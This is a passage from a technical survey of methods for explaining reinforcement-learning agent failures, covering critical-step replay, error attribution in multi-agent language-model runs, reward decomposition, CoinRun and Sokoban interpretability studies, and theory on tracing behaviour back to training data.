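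| Task | Before | Random steps | RICE's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defense | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The critical steps did best on all five tasks, but their advantage over random steps varied. In Hopper, random steps achieved 86 percent of the improvement, and the remaining difference of 15 points is smaller than the control's standard deviation of 39. In HalfCheetah, they achieved 94 percent. The choice of step clearly mattered in driving, where random steps achieved only about a fifth of the improvement.

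Even a clear gain from retraining shows only that the chosen states are good places to practice. Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even if the agent already takes the best action there, so restarting from it teaches the agent little. The agent might learn more from a less critical state. Retraining can also hide differences between explanations. When the StateMask team retrained the weak Breakthrough agent, its win rate rose by 66 to 69 points with steps from each of the four methods.

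The training schedule also affects the results. In a separate malware experiment, an agent retrained only from critical states succeeded 50.8 percent of the time when tests began in those states, but 36.2 percent from the normal start. Ordinary further training had reached 38.8 percent. Mixing starts from the same critical states with normal starts raised the rate to 58.4 percent, and adding the reward for unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2 percent.

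In the malware task, identifying critical steps also helped reveal a flaw in training. The agent often compressed a file several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask gave high importance only to the first compression. This led Cheng and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that it was calculated by comparing each new file with the original instead of the previous version. The agent was therefore rewarded repeatedly for an improvement it had already made. They corrected this, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent, which succeeded 72.0 percent of the time, up from 42.2 percent. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

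### Steps that matter only in combination

Testing one step at a time can miss important steps when one can substitute for another. If an agent needs a key and passes two places where it could pick one up, overriding its action at either place makes little difference, so the test finds neither important. A mask that overrides many steps in the same game can detect that the agent needs one of the two pickups, but it can spare either one, and the choice may depend on the random seed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may also miss a good move and a bad move that offset each other, because randomizing both may leave the return unchanged.

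*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with failures that require two errors. Its method is for language-model agents, which perform tasks by writing text and calling tools such as a search engine. The method resamples the action at one step from the agent's own policy, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times to see how often the run still fails.

When an early action is redrawn, the agent also chooses every later action again. On the grid, redrawing the harmless first move brings the agent back to the square beside the goal, where it now has a 10 percent chance of moving right. The first move therefore appears to matter as much as the fatal one. To avoid this, Shah blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference.

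That rule identifies only one step, so Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame when errors interact. In a test with a planted cause, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent, an effect of 0.7, so the two separate effects add up to 1.4. Redrawing both lowers the rate to 9 percent, a combined effect of only 0.91, which Shapley values split equally, giving 0.455 to each step. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. Real runs have many more steps, and the method needs simulated tools because a replay with real ones could repeat actions such as sending a refund.

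### Finding the decisive error in language-model runs

Most work on language-model agents asks another model to find the error by reading the record of the run, without replaying it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

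Three experts labeled the runs by reading them, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled those by discussion. Although the definition describes an intervention, the labels record the experts' judgments of what would happen. The definition also assumes that the later steps adjust correctly. The real agents might have made another mistake after the correction, which Shah's reruns would reveal.

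The best of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the exact step in only 14.2 percent. Later methods have done better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a run by following the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0 percent of runs from automatically designed systems and 29.1 percent of runs from a hand-built one. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found it in 38.8 and 18.9 percent, respectively. The hand-built system's runs are harder partly because they are longer. They average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the automatically designed systems.

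*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a small statistical model that uses no language model and needs only seconds of ordinary computing. It scored 36.5 and 24.1 percent on the two groups, close to Claude Sonnet 4 on the first and better on the second. The structure of a run can therefore be used to predict a good deal about where experts will place the error, and a high score does not necessarily mean that a method can explain what went wrong.

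Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use reinforcement learning itself to score the steps. They compare how probable an action is under a model trained by reinforcement, $\pi^*$, and under an earlier version of that model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the earlier one. If training has reached the best possible policy under that restriction, this ratio equals the action's advantage for the training objective. On Who&When, the step with the lowest score counts as the error. On the hand-built system's runs, this approach performed almost as well as a method trained specifically for the task. But the score measures how reinforcement changed the scoring model's probability of taking an action. The agents in the benchmark's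 automatically designed systems ran on a different model, GPT-4o, so the score can flag a poor step without explaining why those agents took it.

Some exact-step errors may only reflect different ways of counting. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that models scored much higher on its own set of runs when an answer one step away counted as correct. Some models may have named the moment when the error became visible, while the labels marked the decision that caused it.

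Who&When is also small, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) calls it the only academic dataset in which people have labeled the faulty steps. Its successor, Who&When Pro, replaces expert judgment with planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. These labels rest on an actual change in outcome, but the inserted errors, like other planted causes, may be easier to find than ordinary ones.

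### How the replacement changes the ranking

Random, redrawn and corrected actions measure different things, so they can rank the same steps differently. For example, a retrained grid agent might move right 99 times in 100 when it is next to the goal. That step looks critical if the move is replaced with a random action, which hurts performance, but unimportant if the action is redrawn from the agent's own policy, which nearly always produces the same move.

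Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look for the most harmful small error that a robot trained to imitate demonstrations could make. They train a second network to change the robot's actions, within a tight limit, to make the robot fail. A state's score is the estimated harm from such a change, so a high score marks a state where the robot is vulnerable, even if it never makes a mistake there. In a hammering task, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp, while measures based on all possible actions peaked later, during contact. Ciftci and colleagues also used their scores to filter training demonstrations.

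*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the final reward varies when a search agent's own policy redraws one action. In more than half of 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks, redrawing the action made almost no difference, but in about 10 percent the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4. The reward tended to vary most in states where the agent was undecided between actions. *CARL* therefore uses indecision as a substitute for the full measurement, because it takes less compute, and trains only on the actions taken in those states. The resulting agent answered more accurately than one trained with GRPO, although training updated the policy on 72 percent fewer actions.

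This measure has a serious weakness for explaining failures because it gives low scores to mistakes the agent makes with high probability. When the flawed grid agent moves into the hole 90 percent of the time, the standard deviation of its reward is 0.3, which is below the level Shen and colleagues treat as highly critical. If it moved into the hole 99 percent of the time, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1.

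## Evidence from the agent's forecasts and internal features

Replacing an agent's moves can show which one lost the game, but not why the agent preferred it. The numbers that the network computes while choosing a move may partly explain the preference. Some of these are forecasts of reward, and others represent objects, positions or future moves.

### Splitting a forecast by source of reward

Many agents forecast the expected return from each available action, called the action value $Q(s,a)$, and take the action with the highest estimate. A single estimate doesn't show the reasons behind it. For example, a racing car may swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash, and either could raise the value of swerving by the same amount.

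Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent a separate forecast for each source of reward $c$. The forecasts add up to the action value, and the difference between two actions splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a driving agent comes up behind a parked car and steers left around it instead of braking. The forecasts are invented:

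| Source of reward | Steer left | Brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Arriving on time | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Smooth ride | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Collisions | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Crossing the center line | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | +3 |

With many sources of reward, a full list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 6. Progress alone is worth only 4, but progress and punctuality together are worth 8. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Without either progress or punctuality, the remaining 4 points would not outweigh the 5 points for collision risk. The agent therefore steers left because the gains in progress and punctuality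 outweigh the higher risk of a collision, and the smooth ride and the center line don't affect the choice.

This works only if every forecast is trained using the same next action. After each move, a Q-learning agent adjusts its estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. An earlier method, built to speed up learning, updated each forecast using the next action that was best for its own source of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues update every forecast using the action with the highest total value across all sources, which is the one the agent would take. They prove that each forecast converges to the correct value for the best policy when the values are stored in a table and the agent has enough experience of every action.

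In a small grid world, an agent trained with the earlier method reached the square directly below a treasure chest, then pushed against the wall until the episode ran out. Moving up would have ended the episode with the treasure. The forecast for gold was calculated as if the agent would fetch some gold after bumping into the wall, and the forecast for treasure as if it would open the chest. The total counted both, so every move that kept the episode going scored higher than opening the chest.

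Those forecasts were wrong about the future, but they correctly explained the choice because the agent acted on their sum. Accuracy is therefore separate from fidelity. Juozapaitis and colleagues measured accuracy by calculating the true value of each part, which was possible because the world was so small. Their method's forecasts came very close to the true values, while the earlier method's stayed far from them.

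They also trained agents to land a simulated rocket. The reward included a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely, penalties for using fuel and four shaping rewards. Shaping rewards are extra rewards meant to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined almost every choice, and the crash penalty had little effect. This doesn't show that the agent ignored the risk of crashing. If the rocket would land safely after either action, the two crash forecasts are nearly equal and cancel out when the actions are compared.

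The split forecasts also revealed a bug that would have been hard to spot in a single total. Some agents trained with the earlier method forecast large positive rewards from sources that could only give penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

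These explanations suit agents that choose by comparing action values. In PPO, the value network only helps to train the policy, so splitting its forecast shows what made up the training signal but not how the policy reached its choice. The designers must also be able to divide the reward into meaningful sources. The grid agent's reward can't be divided because its only source is the goal. A later section covers user studies of whether people predict an agent better when they see its forecasts.

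### Splitting a forecast by time

A forecast also may not show when the reward will come, because a risky action and a slow but safe one can have the same value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 53 percent chance of a reward of 1 on the next move and a certain reward of 1 on the seventh move both have a value of about 0.53.

Temporal reward decomposition, the method of *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), replaces the single estimate with a list. The network forecasts the reward for each of the next $N$ steps and adds one number for everything after that:

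$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \text{later rewards}$$

In the example, the list for the gamble starts with 0.53 and continues with zeros, while the list for the safe action has six zeros followed by a 1. If every reward has the same size, each number also gives the probability of a reward at that step. Otherwise, a forecast of 5 could mean a guaranteed reward of 5 or a 50% chance of 10.

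A list of the rewards an agent forecasts at each future step helps explain a failure by locating a wrong expectation. If the agent forecasts a reward three steps ahead and none arrives, a tester knows where in the episode to look. The list doesn't identify the object or event behind the forecast, so it works best alongside a breakdown of the forecast rewards by source.

### Recording what the estimates are based on

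Neither list of forecasts describes the situations the agent's choice is supposed to lead to. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call these the agent's intended outcomes and argue that there is no general way to recover them after ordinary training.

The proof uses a short task without discounting. From the start, the agent can go to an upper or a lower junction. At each junction, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. The best route through either junction earns 2, so someone who sees only that the start has a value of 2 can't tell which junction the agent is heading for.

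The proof assumes that the task has more than one best policy and that the explainer has only a single value estimate. Someone with the full table of action values, a map of where each action leads and the agent's rule for breaking ties could follow the highest values from the start to find its route. The proof therefore rules out inferring an agent's route from the size of its estimates, for example by looking at what other agents with similar estimates did. It doesn't rule out running the agent or examining its network's internals.

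A better reason to record outcomes during training is that an agent's estimates may rest on unrepresentative experience. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of records. Their method showed that the agent stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates gave too much weight to going over 21 after another card. A simulation of future play would not show this inflated risk, because it would deal cards at the real odds.

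Their method keeps a second table, the belief map $H$, alongside the action values. For each state and action, the map records how often the agent should expect to visit every other state and action afterward, with later visits counting for less. It changes whenever the value estimate changes, by the same rule:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^{*}) - H(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

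Here $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^{*}$ is the next action with the highest value. If both tables start at zero and each action in a given state always earns the same reward, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives exactly the agent's value estimate throughout training. For the grid agent's six-move route, the expected visits are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. Only the last move earns a reward, so the value is 0.59.

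The guarantee fails for neural networks because they start with random values. For example, a record of visits could not have explained the grid agent's arbitrary starting estimate of −0.3, because no experience had produced it. Yau and colleagues trained separate networks to approximate belief maps for deep agents and found the results informative, but they warn that such a map can misrepresent what an agent intends.

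The size of the belief maps is another obstacle. Yau and colleagues also tested a taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. Full maps for all the pairs would hold 9 million numbers in total. The maps revealed two equally good routes for the taxi, an ordinary case of the ambiguity in the proof. Even a perfect belief map doesn't show how a network turns a picture into an estimate, which the researchers did not try to explain.

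### From objects on the screen to predicted success

Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined these internal calculations in an agent that plays CoinRun. In this game, the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding saws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the end. The agent learned with PPO over about 2 billion steps. Its network takes one small image at a time as input, has no memory, and outputs a policy and a value estimate. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the predicted probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time taken to reach the coin.

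The network processes the image in layers, each computing a new set of numbers, called activations, from the one before. Hilton and colleagues chose the third of five image-processing layers, where they could recognize objects most easily, and divided the predicted success among its activations. If $A$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the part of the network that turns them into a value, the division is

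$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the program scales all the activations from zero to their actual strength in ten steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the value is to each activation. It then averages each activation's sensitivities over the steps and multiplies the average by the activation itself (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). The results add up to the difference between the value for the real image and the value with every activation at zero. If those values were 0.95 and 0.80, for example, a coin might account for +0.20 and a saw for −0.05.

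A second program grouped activations that tended to contribute together, and the researchers named each group after looking at the images that activated it most. They could then replay an episode and see which objects raised or lowered the forecast at each moment.

The agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through a few of these failures and could usually find a reason. In one, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory of the saw, so it drifted too far to the right, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down", apparently to delay a jump, but it was standing on a box, so it stepped off and landed on an enemy. In a third, the platform below dropped out of view during a jump and the agent fell short. Bad luck often contributed, because the policy draws its actions at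 random and sometimes picks an unlikely one.

These accounts are plausible and specific, but Hilton and colleagues selected the cases by hand. If the first account is correct, the agent should usually survive when the saw stays visible, which a tester could check.

They also looked for steps where the result was much better or worse than the forecast. In one case, the predicted success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a saw. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so a false forecast isn't necessarily the cause of a failure.

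### Blinding the agent to chosen objects

To test their reading of the network, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights. Each group of activations corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of all possible activations. They changed the next layer so that it ignored whatever lay along that direction, using the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. If they had labeled the direction for saws correctly, the edited agent should run into saws more often and otherwise play as before. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

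| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. The second made deaths by left-moving enemies about 29 times as common and also raised deaths by right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can turn around. General damage to the network would have made all kinds of failure more common, so the pattern is strong evidence that these activations help the agent avoid saws and enemies.

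The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. When the saws were invisible to the original agent, it died on them in about 32 percent of levels. The edit produced less than 40 percent of that increase in deaths, and repeated edits could not produce much more than half of it without damaging other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found.

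The attributions were also less reliable than the edits. Occasionally part of a saw received positive credit, as if it made success more likely. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. If coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network can raise its forecast by 2 points by adding 1 for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Both networks would make the same forecasts in every ordinary level, but the wall would receive negative credit in the second. The same correlation makes it hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Later researchers tested this by moving the coin.

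### Varied training and readable features

Hilton and colleagues then trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers judged how many of each agent's features they could interpret, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages for four of the seven sizes.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
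|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels could memorize them. Its predicted success rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. With many levels, memorizing no longer worked, and the network developed features for coins, saws and enemies that applied across levels. Hilton and colleagues propose that readable features tend to appear only where the training is varied. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but not how they look, and the features they could read were those for objects.

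The evidence is limited, partly because the judgments were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5 percent of the features and the other accepted 8.75 percent. The smoothness of the forecasts could also reveal which agents had few training levels. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

Agents that often fail on new levels tend to have features that are hard to interpret, which may make their failures harder to investigate. In one study, researchers could interpret an average of 13 to 20 percent of the features in agents that failed at least a quarter of unseen levels, depending on the number of training levels. For agents that failed about 3 percent or fewer, they could interpret 68 to 85 percent.

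### Planning in Sokoban

Later work looks for representations of future moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents trained without a built-in model of the game play it well, and play better with extra computing time before moving. This looks like planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

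Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one such agent. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square, and it updates that memory three times before each move. They asked whether these numbers encode the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it.

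The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from the network's activations. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 adjustable weights, too few to do much computation of its own. After training on 3,000 episodes, the probes predicted the agent's future moves in 1,000 others far better than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the activations for neighboring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square it concerns.

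The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Between updates, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, a longer route replaced a path that ran into an obstacle.

To test whether the arrows reflected something that affects play or only a by-product, Bush and colleagues changed the plans stored inside the network. They could steer the agent into forming and carrying out the plans they wanted, which is the main evidence that the plans guide its moves. The plans also emerged during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time, which fits their account but is only a correlation.

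Steering shows that the plans matter, but not how the network builds them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a Sokoban network to find out how. They found that the network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory, which they call path channels. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, so the network can extend a path by one square at each update. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. This provides a mechanism for the rerouting that Bush and colleagues observed.

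For a failed puzzle, such a tool could help distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that the agent abandoned. However, Bush and colleagues note that the decoded plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path that the agent goes on to complete. A gap in the arrows may therefore be a probe error. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to this method, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would consist of.

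### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can detect information in a network that the network doesn't use in its decisions. Suppose a layer has two activations, $g_1$, which tracks the distance to a saw, and $g_2$, which tracks the color of the sky. If the agent's tendency to jump depends only on $g_1$, a probe can read the color perfectly from $g_2$, but changing $g_2$ won't affect that tendency. Image networks pass on a lot of unused information because later layers learn to ignore it.

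If saws appeared only under gray skies, $g_2$ would even predict jumping. Comparing a probe of the network's activations with a probe of the raw image, as Bush and colleagues did, shows that the network has made the information easier to extract. Showing that the policy uses the information requires an intervention, such as the CoinRun edits or the Sokoban steering.

A method can also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, attributions and even some causal analyses can likewise yield plausible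 explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

An untrained copy of the agent is therefore a useful control. If a method finds equally convincing saw detectors or plans in the copy, those findings can't explain the trained agent's success. This problem affects the CoinRun edits less, because an untrained network has no ability to avoid saws that an edit could remove.

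### The difficulty of a complete account

Even the best of these studies explain only part of a network. The CoinRun edits left much of the agent's ability to avoid saws intact, and Taufeeque and colleagues call their own account partial. Opinions differ on whether researchers can close such gaps, especially in large language models.

Nick Cammarata, who developed the CoinRun editing method, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. He offers this as a working hypothesis. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in image networks with certain design improvements, compared with almost none in an older network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models also have short descriptions that predict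 when they will be active. Even with a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to find which combination of neurons produced a particular failure.

Two large research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. One of its newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful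 descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains the change in priorities at Anthropic. For years the team's main goal was to understand a network fully by breaking it into readable components and describing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of what caused a model's unwanted behavior. Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defense.

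## What theory says about tracing an agent back to its training

The methods described so far examine an agent after training. To trace its behavior back to the training, a researcher has to work out how the agent would have turned out if part of its experience had been missing. This question has a fairly clear meaning in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples, because deleting one photograph from an image classifier's training set doesn't change the other photographs.

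In online training, removing an experience also changes the later ones. For example, the grid agent's first fall into the hole made it more likely to fall again, because its value estimate was so low that a fall looked better than expected. Without that update, the agent would have reached the goal from the same square a little more often, and later rounds would have produced different records, which would have changed the policy again.

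### Two ways to remove an experience

Rege describes training as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner collects data and then updates its state, which for a neural network is the numbers that define it. Every update has a strength, normally 1. If the strength is set to 0, the learner still collects the data but learns nothing from it.

The replay effect compares two learners on the same log, the complete record of one training run. The altered learner skips one update and then learns from exactly the data that the original learner collected. The recollection effect keeps the log only up to the round in question, and from there each learner collects its own data:

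$$\Delta_{\text{replay}}(z_{1:T}) = F\bigl(\theta'(z_{1:T})\bigr) - F\bigl(\theta(z_{1:T})\bigr)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{recollect}}(z_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}'\bigl[F(\theta') \mid z_{1:t}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\theta) \mid z_{1:t}\bigr]$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the full log and $z_{1:t}$ is the log through round $t$, the round with the skipped update. The final states of the original and altered learners are $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and $F$ is whatever the researcher measures, such as the return. $\mathbb{E}$ and $\mathbb{E}'$ average over the futures that the original and altered learners might collect, respectively.

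If the later data don't depend on the learner, as in supervised learning and offline training, the recollection effect equals the replay effect averaged over possible futures.

### Three answers about one reward

Rege illustrates the difference with a bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines. There are two arms, 0 and 1, and the learner's state is a single number $p$, its probability of pulling arm 1. After each pull, the learner updates $p$ by the rule

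$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \eta\, w R \left( \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{arm 1}]}{p} - \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{arm 0}]}{1-p} \right)$$

The logit of $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and rises with $p$. The step size is $\eta$, the strength of the update is $w$, and the reward $R$ is 1 or 0. A reward makes the learner more likely to pull the same arm again, while $p$ stays the same if there is no reward. The rule divides by the probability of the arm pulled, so a reward from a rarely pulled arm has a larger effect.

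Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.6 and arm 0 with probability 0.4. In the first round, the learner pulls arm 1 and gets a reward, which raises the logit from 0 to 1 and $p$ to 0.73. Without this update, $p$ would have stayed at 0.5. The table shows both versions through a second and final round.

| Second round | Chance, update kept | Chance, update skipped | Final $p$, update kept | Final $p$, update skipped | Difference in $p$ |
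|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.73 | −0.11 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| No reward | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.23 |

If the actual run continued with a second rewarded pull of arm 1, the replay effect of skipping the first update is −0.11. Averaged over all the futures the original learner might have logged, it is about −0.16. The recollection effect is larger, at −0.21. The original learner ends with an average $p$ of 0.73, while a learner that skips the update and collects its own second round ends with 0.52.

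The recollection effect is also hard to see in a single comparison, because the second round's outcome is random. If a researcher ran each version once from the second round onward, the learner that skipped the update would end up with the higher $p$ about 9 percent of the time, wrongly suggesting that the first reward had discouraged arm 1.

### The three parts of an attribution question

Each of these figures is a correct answer to a different question. Rege argues that a question about the influence of training data is incomplete until it specifies what the researcher changes, what happens to the later data, and what the researcher measures.

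The change might affect one record, a whole episode or every appearance of a question repeated in a language model's training. Rege attributes effects to a single occurrence, because the same experience can have different effects at different times. In the bandit, a rewarded pull of arm 1 raises $p$ by 0.23 in the first round but by only 0.11 if it happens again in the second.

Data from later in training can stay fixed, or the altered learner can collect it again, either for a few rounds or for the rest of training. The measurement might be the probability of one action, the final agent's return, or the behavior of a checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved partway through training).

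The question of whether the early falls caused the grid agent's failure leaves all three parts unspecified. If a researcher removes the falls and keeps the later records, almost all of those records follow the top route, so the policy beside the hole stays close to its arbitrary initial state. If the agent collects its later data again, it may learn the bottom row properly, or it may settle on that row and leave a similar flaw in the right-hand column. A researcher who measured only the return from the usual starting square might find no effect, because the two routes are equally long.

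Two attribution methods can disagree about the same record and both be accurate. Hu and colleagues' method, for example, uses only recent records and a nearby checkpoint, so its scores don't measure a record's effect on the agent at the end of training.

### What replay leaves out

The gap between −0.16 and −0.21 comes from the change in which futures are likely. Rege proves a general version of this for small changes in the strength of an update:

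$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{recollect}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{I}_{\text{replay}}\right] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

Each $\mathcal{I}$ is the rate at which the result changes as the update gets stronger. The sum runs over all possible futures $c$, where $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of that future changes and $F(c)$ is the result it leads to. The correction is zero if the update doesn't change the probability of any future, or if all futures lead to the same result.

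The same split works when the learner skips the update completely, but with the full change in each probability and the altered learner's results. In the bandit, the correction is (0.30 − 0.44) × 0.73 + (0.20 − 0.11) × 0.27 + (0.50 − 0.45) × 0.50, or about −0.05. Adding this to −0.16 gives −0.21, so replay leaves out about a quarter of the effect, mainly because the altered learner is less likely to get a second reward from arm 1.

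Rege proves that, in general, no number of replays is enough to infer the correction, even for someone who knows how likely every future was in the original run and how any change to the update would alter the result in each of them.

The proof uses a learner whose state is a single number. After the first round, the state is 0 if the learner makes the update and −1 if it skips the update. The environment then sends a signal of 1 or 0, which becomes the learner's final state. On a fixed log, skipping the update doesn't change the final state, because the signal is the same either way.

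Environments differ in how the signal depends on the learner's state. When the state is 0, the chance that the signal is 1 is always 50 percent. When the state is −1, that chance might be 12 percent in one environment and 88 percent in another. The recollection effect is then −0.38 in the first and +0.38 in the second, although every possible replay gives identical results in both. The logs don't record how the environment would have responded to a learner in a different state.

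### When the effects have opposite signs

Replay can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Rege's proof, arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 nearly always does. The bandit learner starts with $p$ at 0.25, and a rewarded pull of arm 1 raises $p$ to 0.5. The second update has a step size above 1, large enough to change the usual pattern.

The rule divides by the probability of the chosen arm, so a learner with a lower $p$ gets a bigger boost from a rewarded pull of arm 1. The step is large enough that this boost more than makes up for the lower starting point. On fixed logs, a slightly stronger first update therefore lowers the final $p$ on average. When the learner instead collects new data in the second round, a stronger first update raises the final $p$, because it makes the learner more likely to pull arm 1 in that round, and that pull largely determines the final $p$.

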